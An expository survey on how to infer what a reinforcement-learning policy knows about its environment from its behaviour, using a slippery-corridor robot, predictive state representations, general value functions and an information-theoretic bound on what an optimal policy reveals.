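# Measuring what a reinforcement-learning policy knows about its environment from its behaviour

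## What it means for a policy to know its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or control software, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one agent can pursue many goals. The transition function gives the probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s' after the agent takes action a in state s. Under partial observability, the agent observes only part of the state. For example, a robot's camera may not show what is around a corner.

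A model-based agent plans with a transition function that its designers supply or that it learns explicitly. A model-free agent has no explicit transition function and instead learns from experience how to act, or how much reward to expect from a state or an action. Standard model-free methods choose an action in a single pass through a learned policy or value function, without searching through possible futures. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), they usually hold their knowledge implicitly, in their parameters.

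A reinforcement-learning agent may learn a good deal about how its environment works even though nobody sets it that task, but it is difficult to tell how much from what the agent does. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, give a practical reason for trying. Machine-learning systems often fail in unfamiliar situations, and observers would have a better idea of when to trust a system if they could work out from its performance alone how accurate its picture of the world is.

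### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, with a charger in the rightmost cell. The robot can try to move left or right. The floor is slippery, so each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Each attempt gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the charger.

The best policy is to go right in every cell. From the left-hand end, the robot needs four successful moves, which take 4/0.7, or about 5.7, attempts on average. If only one move in ten succeeded, the average would be 40 attempts. Going right would still be best, as it is for any success probability above zero, because a successful move left adds distance and a failed one wastes an attempt. Someone who watched the robot's choices would see "right" every time and could not tell whether the success probability was 0.7 or 0.1, however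 long they watched. The robot can also behave perfectly without knowing which cell it is in.

A small change to the task makes the robot's best choice depend on the success probability. Suppose a lift at the left-hand end carries the robot to the charger for a fixed price, shown on the door. Walking costs 5.7 units on average, so a robot that chooses well should walk when the lift costs six units and ride when it costs five. Walking at a price of six makes sense only if the success probability is above 4/6, or about 0.67, and riding at a price of five makes sense only if it is below 4/5, or 0.8. These two choices therefore place the probability between 0.67 and 0.8, and testing more prices would narrow the range further.

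### Four senses of "knows"

The statement that the robot knows the 0.7 can mean at least four things. The weakest is that an observer can infer the 0.7 from the robot's policy, as the lift prices make possible. Harwood and colleagues use this sense, and they make no claim about the form that a model inside the agent would take. Any given policy is optimal in only some of the possible environments, so an observer who learns that it is optimal can rule out the rest. This inference requires the observer to assume that the robot chooses well and to have a correct account of its goal.

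Whether the agent acts as if it believed the fact is a separate question, since an agent can act on a falsehood. Suppose the robot learned on a drier floor, where nine moves in ten succeeded, and its owner then moved it to the slippery corridor. It would refuse a lift that costs five units, because walking used to cost 4.4, even though walking now costs 5.7. Its behaviour fits a belief that the success probability is above 0.8. An observer who assumed the robot was competent here could reasonably attribute that belief to it, but would wrongly conclude that the belief is true of the corridor.

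Some philosophers would call that a belief without investigating further. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which place belief in internal representations, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by its correspondence to behaviour. Daniel Dennett's interpretationism also requires no particular internal structure. On this view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, a system has beliefs and desires if describing it in those terms explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

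However, it is easy to attribute as-if beliefs to a policy. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to fit a model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random, and so did not have to learn anything.

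A fact may also be encoded inside the network, so that someone could read it from the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small model trained to predict some feature of the environment from the activations. A network can encode a feature without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that language networks encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In controlled tests, the networks encoded such properties well above chance even when they occurred in the data as random noise.

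In the most demanding sense, an agent knows a fact only if it uses the fact to choose, so that changing the stored value could change the choice. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, uses go-karts to distinguish storing information from using it. One kart estimates the shape of the coming turn from a camera and plans for it. Another drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course. If someone swapped a right turn for a left turn at the last moment, the planning kart would take the turn badly, while the bumping kart would do as well as it always does on left turns. If the bumping kart also had a hard drive that recorded everything its sensors picked up, it would hold more information about the track than the planning kart, but it would drive the same way as before.

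Flint considered measuring knowledge by how much such a swap damages performance, but gave a counterexample in which a ship charts a coastline accurately and sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, yet it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar split among theories of mental content. Some hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and others that it represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards. Chalmers reports that many people believe neither principle is enough alone.

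Without the lift, three different versions of the corridor robot would behave identically. The first is wired to go right. The second has the same wiring and a memory chip that stores "0.7", which nothing reads. The third uses the 0.7 in a planning calculation at every step, and the result is always "right". Watching the robots therefore can't reveal which of them stores or uses the number. Even changing the planning robot's 0.7 to 0.3 wouldn't alter its actions. If the lift were available at six units, the same change would make the robot take it, because the robot would now calculate 13.3 units for walking. A test of whether a policy uses a fact therefore needs a task in which that fact affects what the policy does.

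### States, transitions and causes

Agents can also differ in what they know about. The corridor robot might know which cell it is in or how likely a move is to succeed, and it can know either without knowing the other. Much confusion in this field comes from authors using the phrase "world model" for both kinds of knowledge.

Richens and colleagues follow reinforcement learning usage in defining a world model as any approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error stays within a bound: |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε. In the corridor, it would contain entries such as a probability of 0.7 that "right" in cell 2 leads to cell 3, and of 0.3 that it leaves the agent in cell 2. With such a model, one can predict the outcome of a sequence of actions that nobody has tried yet.

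In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term differently. They require only that the network represent the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. "State representation" is a clearer name for this. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a real living room, w. A camera (the observation function α) turns the room into an image, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations. A function g then reads the robot's position on a floor plan from those activations. The network contains the state representation if g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), where φ(w) is the position determined directly from the room. In practice, an approximate match is enough.

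Both g and φ have to be simple. For g this often means a linear function, and for φ it can mean a description that a person could follow. Without that restriction one could pick a very elaborate g and "find" almost anything, while learning little about the network. Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The representation is learned if no comparably simple function could have read it straight from the input.
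- It is emergent if no comparably simple function could read it from the output, since a network whose task is to report the robot's position will obviously represent that position.
- It is causal if its value determines some aspect of the output that varies.

Their example of the causal condition is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The corridor robot without a lift could never meet this condition for its cell number, however clearly its activations encoded that number, because it outputs "right" in every cell.

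The same system can meet one definition and fail the other. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. By the standard of Richens and colleagues, a policy that fixes the transition probabilities contains a world model regardless of its inner workings, even if it is an enormous table. The better standard depends on what one wants to know. Being able to recover the probabilities is enough to establish that the policy contains the information. Li and colleagues care more about whether good performance could carry over to situations outside the test, for which a table has no entries.

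A policy can also know the causal structure of its environment, which cannot always be worked out from the full transition function. Suppose the charger has a lamp that is on exactly when current flows. The transition function gives the probability that both will be on at the next step, but not whether the current lights the lamp or the lamp's switch lets the current through. An engineer who unscrewed the bulb would get different results in the two cases. Richens and colleagues conclude, partly from an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, that an agent facing new goals in an unchanged environment can choose optimally with the transition function alone, but an agent that must adapt to changes in the environment needs to know more about what causes what.

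### What an investigator can get at

Auditors of AI systems usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they use "grey-box" inconsistently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has deployment logs, prompts and records of tool calls but none of the model's internals, while in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access includes some activations. For measuring what a policy knows, it is more exact to list what the investigator has, from least to most.

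Logged behaviour ranks lowest, but an outside regulator who arrives after an incident may have little else. A log from the corridor would show the robot's cell and action at each step, and a reader could calculate from it that about seven moves in ten succeeded. That rate is evidence about the floor. The robot's choice of actions doesn't reveal the 0.7, because it chose "right" at every step.

Free queries are a large improvement because the investigator picks the goals and situations. The lift with its changing price is one such query. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the advantage as prospective inspection, meaning that the auditor can ask how the system would behave in cases that have not come up. Most current third-party evaluations of AI models work at this level, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Richens and colleagues show that suitably chosen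 goals are enough to extract an approximate transition function from a goal-conditioned policy.

Value estimates come next. These are the agent's own numbers for the reward it expects from a state or an action. An accurate estimate for the left-hand cell of the corridor is −5.7. Anyone who knows that the charger is four cells away and that each attempt gives a reward of −1 can divide 4 by 5.7 to recover the 0.7, without needing a lift. The 0.7 can't be recovered from the policy alone, because the policy specifies only the action "right". Goldie and Richens (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that value estimates learned for a rich enough set of reward functions determine a unique and accurate world model.

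In principle, a policy's activations and weights contain everything its behaviour could reveal, and often much more, because the policy is a function of them. There are still good reasons to see how much can be learned without them, the plainest being that the owner may refuse access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their models' internals, although some do publish their weights.

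The other reason is that a probe is itself a trained model, so its success may partly reflect what the probe itself learned. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that a complex probe may infer features "that are not actually used by the network". Richens and colleagues add that because researchers train probes on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both together. Their own method takes only the policy as input and needs no refitting when the agent or the environment changes.

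They concede that a measure that looks only at behaviour may understate what an agent has learned, because an agent with an accurate world model can still act badly if it plans badly. A probe of its internals might succeed in such a case. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state the general objection in the title of their paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Philosophers have had the same disagreement about how to interpret people. Donald Davidson's interpreter had to work out a person's beliefs from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts. According to Chalmers, the behavioural programme has gradually lost ground to the physical one.

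### Can an agent do without a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligent behaviour needs much of a model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. His robots Tom and Jerry were toy cars with four one-bit infrared sensors each, and their whole control program fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. They avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving objects. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) reported a series of robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks did allow some internal quantities. An earlier robot, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force and steered by the sum.

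The opposing view, that acting well requires a model of the environment, goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem proves less than its title states. Richens and colleagues point out that, under strong assumptions, it shows only that a good regulator has a deterministic policy, which could be as simple as going right in every state. They make the stronger claim that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

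The two sides are less opposed than they look. Brooks was attacking explicit models that engineers design and build in, and as Harwood and colleagues note, this leaves open whether successful systems rely on implicit ones. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) use "implicit" for a model that the agent is not optimised to have, but that emerges as a by-product of estimating future reward. The number of goals also matters. With a single charger and no lift, the corridor robot is the kind of system Brooks had in mind, and the 0.7 need not exist anywhere inside it. Once the same robot has to choose well at every price on the lift door, its choices must track the 0.7 more and more closely, whether or not it has an explicit model.

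## Defining knowledge as predictions: predictive state representations

The corridor has five cells, so an observer can number them and ask whether the robot knows which one it is in. In many environments, nobody has such a list of states. The agent receives only a stream of observations, and different sets of hidden states could account for the same stream. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) defines a system's state as a set of predictions about what an agent would observe if it took certain actions, so the definition doesn't rely on hidden states.

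A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. Its prediction is the probability that o₁ and then o₂ will occur if the agent takes a₁ and then a₂. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and p(t|h) is the prediction for test t after that history. Someone who knew the predictions for all tests would know everything about how the system could behave from then on.

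There are infinitely many tests, but the predictions for a few of them, the core tests Q, may be enough to calculate the rest. In the linear version of the theory, every other prediction is a weighted sum of the core predictions:

p(t|h) = p(Q|h)ᵀm_t

Here p(Q|h) is the list of core predictions and m_t is a list of weights, which depends on the test but not on the history. After the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates its prediction for each core test q by the usual rule for conditional probability:

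p(q|hao) = p(aoq|h) / p(ao|h) = p(Q|h)ᵀm_aoq / p(Q|h)ᵀm_ao

The numerator is the probability of observing o after a and then passing the test q. The denominator is the probability of observing o after a. Both are predictions for tests, so the agent can calculate them from its current core predictions without looking back at the history.

### The float/reset system

Littman and colleagues illustrate the theory with a system of five positions in a row. The action "float" (f) moves the system one place left or right with equal probability, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" (r) sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the system is reset when it is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise.

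Only whether a reset would produce a 1 is uncertain. Immediately after a reset, the probability is 1. It is 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six. It keeps falling towards 0.2. An agent that remembered only its last ten steps could not predict this exactly, because after ten floats in a row it would no longer remember the last reset.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, a paper first presented in 2004, use five core tests: r1, f0r1, f0f0r1, f0f0f0r1 and f0f0f0f0r1. The third, for example, is the probability that a reset will produce a 1 after two more floats. Immediately after a reset, the predictions are [1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375]. When the system floats once, each prediction moves one place to the left, because "after one more float" has become "now". Only the last place needs a calculation, with the weights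 0.0625, −0.0625, −0.75, 0.75 and 1:

0.0625 × 1 − 0.0625 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.375 = 0.3125

The new state is [0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125]. The denominator in the update rule is 1 here, because a float always produces a 0.

### Why a few tests are enough

Singh and colleagues define the system-dynamics matrix, which has a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test. Each cell holds p(t|h). They treat the matrix as the system itself rather than as a model of it. It has infinitely many rows and columns, but many columns are redundant. Its rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is k, the k columns in such a set are enough to reproduce all the others, and their tests can serve as core tests.

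A hidden-state model with k states can't produce a matrix of rank greater than k. Such a model summarises a history as a belief state, a list of k probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let U be a table with k rows that gives the probability of passing each test from each hidden state. The prediction for a test after a given history is the average of the k numbers in that test's column of U, weighted by the belief state. The whole matrix is therefore the product BU, where each row of B is the belief state for one history, and its rank is at most k because U has only k rows. A linear predictive representation thus never needs more core tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Singh and colleagues also cite a system of rank 3, found by Herbert Jaeger, that no finite hidden-state model reproduces. A linear predictive representation can reproduce it because its weights, unlike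 probabilities, may be negative.

The rank is the number of tests needed when predictions are combined only by weighted sums. Nonlinear calculations may need fewer. In float/reset, the predictions for r1 and f0r1 together determine how many floats have occurred since the last reset, so two tests could replace the five. Singh and colleagues also describe a k-bit register in which only the leftmost bit is visible. An agent can rotate the register either way or flip the visible bit. A hidden-state model needs 2ᵏ states and a linear predictive representation needs 2ᵏ core tests, but a nonlinear one needs only k + 1, so a 20-bit register takes 21 tests instead of more than a million.

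Learning such a representation from data is harder than defining it. *Learning Predictive State Representations* (Singh, Littman and colleagues, 2003) introduced the first algorithm for this, which took the core tests as given and learned the weights. Its average squared error on float/reset fell to about 0.0001. It also learned a two-state system correctly in all 100 runs, while a model that remembered only the last three steps had an error of 0.03. But its error stayed at 0.07 on a small maze with random slips and was 0.17 or more on a hallway problem with 58 core tests.

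### From distinguished histories to a bound on memory

The idea that a state is whatever makes a difference to the future is older than reinforcement learning. In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Two strings can lead to the same state exactly when, whatever ending is added to both, the machine should accept both or reject both. The smallest possible machine has one state for each group of strings that can share a state. For example, a machine that recognises binary numbers divisible by three needs three states, one for each possible remainder, however long the numbers are.

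In a predictive representation, two histories lead to the same state if and only if every test has the same probability after both, which means their rows in the system-dynamics matrix are identical. The tests cover reward only if the agent can observe it. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that a model can predict every observation and still miss differences in reward.

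The same reasoning can measure a policy's memory. Suppose an investigator gives a policy two different histories, each followed by the same further observations, and the policy then acts differently (or, if it chooses at random, has different action probabilities). Its memory must have differed at the end of the two histories, because identical memories followed by identical inputs would have produced identical behaviour. The shared continuation has to include at least one observation, because otherwise the policy might only be reacting to different current observations, which takes no memory.

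The investigator can make a table with a row for each history, a column for each continuation, and the policy's action in each cell. If the table has N different rows, the policy must have at least N memory states, or log₂N bits of memory. The true number may be higher, because an untested continuation might distinguish two histories whose rows look the same. The investigator must be able to query the policy freely, because a log of ordinary behaviour will rarely contain the same continuation after many different histories. The compression and distinction scores that researchers use to test sequence models are based on the same comparison between histories.

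How much memory the investigator finds depends heavily on the task. Suppose someone else operates the float/reset system while the agent watches, and occasionally offers the agent a choice between a fixed payment and a bet that pays one unit if a reset produces a 1. The agent should bet whenever the probability of a 1 is higher than the payment.

| Fixed payment | When the best policy bets | Memory states needed |
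|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always | 1 |
| 0.6 | Only straight after a reset | 2 |
| 0.4 | Up to two floats after a reset | 4 |
| 0.3 | Up to six floats after a reset | 8 |

At a payment of 0.4, the agent must distinguish between zero, one, two, and three or more floats. It should bet after zero floats and after one, but it can't treat the two histories the same, because two more floats would make the bet right in the first case and wrong in the second. At 0.1 it can bet every time and remember nothing, although the system has five hidden positions. At 0.3 it needs more memory states than the system has positions, because it must track a probability that keeps changing. To choose well at every possible payment, an agent would need to count floats without limit.

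The gap can be very large. A 20-bit register has over a million states, but a policy rewarded only for naming its visible bit needs no memory. So a low count doesn't show that the environment is simple or that the agent can't learn more about it.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that an agent loses nothing by being uncertain about the hidden state if and only if a single action is best in every state that its history leaves possible, apart from states with probability zero. They also study a choice between two actions that each move an object to an uncertain point on a plane, where the loss is the squared distance from a goal g. The difference between the two expected losses is κ − 2g·d, where κ is the difference between the actions' expected squared distances from the origin and d is the difference between their average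 end points. Since d has two coordinates, three numbers are enough to choose the best action for every goal on the plane, however many hidden states there are. Each of these numbers can take many values, so the agent may still need far more than three memory states.

Information that an agent seems to remember may also be present in its current input. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent with no memory in a game where it collects materials such as wood, stone and diamond. Its value estimate fell almost to zero over the episode, as though it were counting the rewards it had already collected. But the agent's input includes its inventory, so it could have read its progress from there. When the researchers added items to the inventory and changed nothing else, the estimate generally fell.

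### What successful bets require

A policy can also remember things that are irrelevant to the future, and the table of actions would include those distinctions too. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) starts instead from an agent's success and asks which distinctions that success requires. The agent bets on whether a test's observations will occur, someone carries out the test's actions, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

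Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a test has probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other, so the right bets are opposite. A policy whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way, or mix its bets in the same proportions, so its average regret over the two is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). For γ = 0.3, this is 0.375. If an agent's overall average regret is only 0.03, it can be merging such histories in at most 8% of the cases on which it bets, since 0.375 × 0.08 = 0.03. Nayebi's theorem thus allows for occasional mistakes and random choices, but it covers only the distinctions that the bets test.

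Even perfect bets of this kind don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which, after a certain history, some of the tests' probabilities differ but the best bet on every test is the same. The solution, as with the changing price of the lift, is to vary the alternative offered to the agent. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An investigator who offers K evenly spaced lotteries can estimate the test's probability from how often the agent prefers the test. After three floats, for example, the chance that a reset will produce a 1 is 0.375. If ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent will prefer the test to the lowest four, which gives an estimate of 4/10, or 0.4. For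 an imperfect agent, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most twice the agent's average regret plus 1/(4K²).

If the environment has a linear predictive representation, threshold bets can also recover its update rule. After each of several histories, the investigator estimates the predictions for the core tests and for each core test preceded by one more action and observation. With enough different histories, the investigator can solve for the rule's weights. Nayebi suggests this could work in practice for restricted systems that can be reset. These results are theorems, and Nayebi does not try the procedure on trained agents.

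### Knowledge stored as predictions

A predictive test specifies an exact sequence of actions. Much useful knowledge is looser, such as the knowledge that a robot will hit something within a few seconds if it keeps moving. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, express it with general value functions. These predict the total of any signal under some policy, as an ordinary value function does for reward. Four choices define the question: the policy π to follow, the signal r to add up at each step, the rule γ for when to stop, and a final amount z to add at the end. If the agent starts with action a in state s and stops at step T, the answer is

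q(s,a; π,γ,r,z) = E[r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)]

For example, a prediction of the time until a collision uses the policy "drive forward", a signal of 1 at every step and a final amount of 0, and the count stops when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold. A mobile robot learned to predict this time accurately. It also learned to predict how long it would take to stop spinning, and adjusted that prediction when the researchers moved it from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor.

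In another experiment, the robot turned at random for 100,000 steps while eight learning processes each learned a nearly perfect policy for maximising a different sensor reading. An observer would have seen only random turns until the researchers paused the learning and let one of the new policies control the robot.

Engineers still use the method. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies it to predict how long a machine will last and which kind of fault will make it fail.

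### Is an accurate prediction knowledge?

Sutton and colleagues judge a general value function's accuracy by how closely its numbers match the true expected totals, and they propose extending this standard to all knowledge of the world. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, explicitly claims that all knowledge reduces to predictions about what an agent would sense if it acted in certain ways. For example, knowing that your keys are in your pocket means predicting that you would feel them there if you reached in. In a thought experiment, Ring builds up twelve layers of such predictions, from pixels and touch sensors to walls, rooms and floor plans.

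Kearney and Pilarski (2019) object in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* that accuracy is not enough to make a prediction knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally required knowledge to be justified as well as true, to rule out lucky guesses, and a predictor that outputs random numbers will sometimes be right. Averaging the error over a longer period doesn't solve the problem. Kearney and Pilarski compared two predictors of the elbow angle of a robotic arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One predictor's output rose and fell before the angle did. The other only followed the current angle, yet its error was lower throughout.

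Such a mistake can spread to other predictions built on the faulty one. In *What's a Good Prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) placed an agent in a walled pen in the game Minecraft and had it predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One predictor used the agent's view of the pen. The other had a single constant input, so it could only reflect what the agent had recently touched. The second predictor scored better on a standard running estimate of learning error, but its output was useless for predicting what the agent would touch if it turned left or right. The errors of those further predictions didn't reveal the fault either. The researchers found it only by comparing the predictions with the agent's actual surroundings. They recommend checking whether a prediction draws on relevant features, which requires access to the agent's internal learning process.

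Defenders of the predictive view have several replies. Ring's definition of knowledge requires a representation to generalise by predicting the consequences of actions from incomplete information, and a predictor that only follows the present does not do this. *Introspective Agents* (2016) proposes that agents should also track how confident they can be in each prediction, which they can check without human help by carrying out the procedure and observing the result. The theory of core tests offers a stronger reply, since it never treats one accurate prediction as the state. The core predictions must together determine every other prediction, which the constant-input predictor failed to do. Bets would also reveal this predictor's failure, because an agent that relied on it would bet badly just before a collision.

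Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, argue that a general value function can't represent the fact that the wall an agent has just hit is the same wall it hit ten steps ago, because the function blends all of the agent's past experience into one expectation. They suggest that a model built from many predictions, with explicit transitions between states, might be able to. Under the predictive definition of state, hitting the same wall twice differs from hitting two different walls only if the difference could affect something the agent later observes, such as a dent from the first collision. If it could, some test separates the two cases, and a complete predictive state must reflect the difference. Otherwise the two cases are the same state, and anyone who thinks the agent would still be missing a fact has to reject the definition.

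## How much one optimal policy reveals about its environment

Threshold bets need an agent that will respond to many different offers, but an observer may have only one policy, optimal for one reward function. Harwood and colleagues calculated exactly how much such a policy reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. If the observer starts out treating every possible transition function as equally likely, learning which deterministic policy is optimal gives n log₂ m bits of information about the transition function. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. With three states and two actions, the policy reveals 3 bits.

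For the result to hold, the agent must see the full state, its reward must depend only on the states it visits, and some states must be more rewarding than others. The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed number of steps, or long-run average reward.

### The proof

A deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. With three states and the actions a and b, there are eight: aaa, aab, aba and so on, where the letters give the actions in states 1, 2 and 3. Each of the eight is the best policy in exactly one-eighth of all possible environments.

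To see why, take any environment in which aaa is best, and swap the transition probabilities of the two actions in state 2, so that b now does there what a did before. The policy aba then moves the agent around the new environment as aaa did around the old one, and earns the same reward. Every other policy also has a counterpart that earns the same reward, so aba is best in the new environment.

Making the exchange twice restores the original environment, so each environment in which aaa is best has exactly one partner in which aba is best. The exchange only swaps some of the numbers that describe an environment, so it doesn't stretch or shrink the space of environments, and the two sets have the same volume. A similar exchange links any other pair of policies.

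The count could be wrong if two policies tie, as they do in an environment where both actions do the same thing. Harwood and colleagues show that the environments with ties take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area. The difference between two policies' rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This difference can't be zero everywhere, because any two policies earn different rewards in some environment.

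The space of environments thus divides into mⁿ equal parts, one for each possible optimal policy. An observer who learns the policy learns which part contains the true environment, and so gains log mⁿ = n log m bits of information.

### How little that is

For each state and action, a transition function contains n probabilities that add up to one, so n − 1 of them can vary freely. Specifying an environment therefore takes nm(n−1) real numbers, or 12 in the three-state example. The 3 bits from the optimal policy cut the space of possible environments to an eighth of its volume. Cutting it by a factor of ten for each of the 12 numbers would take about 40 bits. The gap grows with the number of states. With 100 states and four actions, the optimal policy reveals 200 bits about an environment that takes 39,600 numbers to specify.

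A two-state example shows what kind of information the bits contain. Suppose a machine is either working or broken and earns a reward only while it works. At each step, its operator can oil it or leave it alone. Four numbers describe this environment: the chance that the machine will be working at the next step, for each state and action. The best policy chooses whichever action gives the higher chance in the current state, so it reveals 2 bits, one comparison for each state.

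If the best policy is to oil the working machine, the observer's estimate of the chance that it keeps working rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with oiling and falls to 1/3 without it. But the true chances could be 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.6 and 0.01. With more states, each comparison also depends on what happens later, but the policy still reveals only which action is better, not by how much.

### Back to the corridor

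An observer who knows the corridor's layout learns nothing about the success probability from a policy of always going right. This is compatible with the theorem because the observer starts with different beliefs. For any prior beliefs about the environment, the information gained is the observer's initial uncertainty about which policy will turn out to be optimal:

I(X;Π) = H(Π) = −Σ p(π) log p(π)

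Here X is the environment, Π is its optimal policy, and p(π) is the probability that the observer gives to π being optimal. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log N when there are N equally likely possibilities. The entropy of Π can't exceed n log m, which it reaches when the observer considers all mⁿ policies equally likely. This happens under a uniform prior and, as Harwood and colleagues prove, under any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. An observer who knows the corridor doesn't have such a prior. They are certain that "right" leads right, so relabelling the actions in one cell would produce an environment they have already ruled out.

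The table compares four observers. The robot makes a choice in only four cells, because the episode ends at the charger. The last three observers know the layout and consider every success probability equally likely.

| What the observer is unsure of | Possible optimal policies | Bits gained | What the bits are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the two actions | 16 | 4 | Which action is better in each cell |
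| The success probability, and which button is which in each cell | 16 | 4 | The buttons only |
| The success probability | 1 | 0 | – |
| The success probability, with a lift that costs six units | 3 | 1.58 | The success probability |

The second observer suspects that an electrician crossed the wires of the two buttons in some cells, with an even chance for each cell. This prior stays the same under relabelling, and the policy reveals the full 4 bits. All 4 bits are about the wiring, because any success probability above zero would have led to the same policy. So the observer may learn nothing about the number of interest even when the policy reveals as many bits as possible.

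With the lift, the robot should walk to the charger from every cell if the success probability is above 2/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it should take the lift if it is already at the left-hand end. Below 1/3, it should also go left from the second cell to reach the lift. The three ranges are equally likely, so the policy reveals log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. Offering an agent many goals can reveal much more, including a good approximation of the whole transition function.

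### Whose information it is

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs, but it is not a claim about each individual agent. Suppose someone chooses a three-state policy by tossing a coin for each state. The policy will be optimal by luck in one-eighth of environments. An observer who learns that it is optimal gains the same 3 bits, but those bits come from whoever established that the policy was optimal, since the coin had no connection with the environment.

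The bound applies more naturally to a training process that finds the optimal policy in whatever environment it is given. The policy it produces has to vary with the environment, so the process must transfer n log m bits from the environment into the policy. A table of the policy takes exactly the same space, since choosing among m actions takes log m bits for each of the n states. In effect, the theorem shows that no part of this table is redundant. A planner that stored all 12 numbers describing a three-state environment would reveal no more through its policy than a table of three actions.

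To gain these bits, the observer must know the agent's goal and that its policy is exactly optimal. Optimality is hard to establish without already knowing the environment. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work, along with policies that use memory or choose actions at random.

### The good regulator theorem

Control theorists asked what success requires long before this. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state S with an action R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. They called a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy H(Z), making the outcome as predictable as possible.

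If a regulator chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes such actions. Alfred Harwood's *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, in one of which the regulator chooses at random. One outcome has probability 5/6 and the other 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces the more common outcome instead, the entropy falls to zero.

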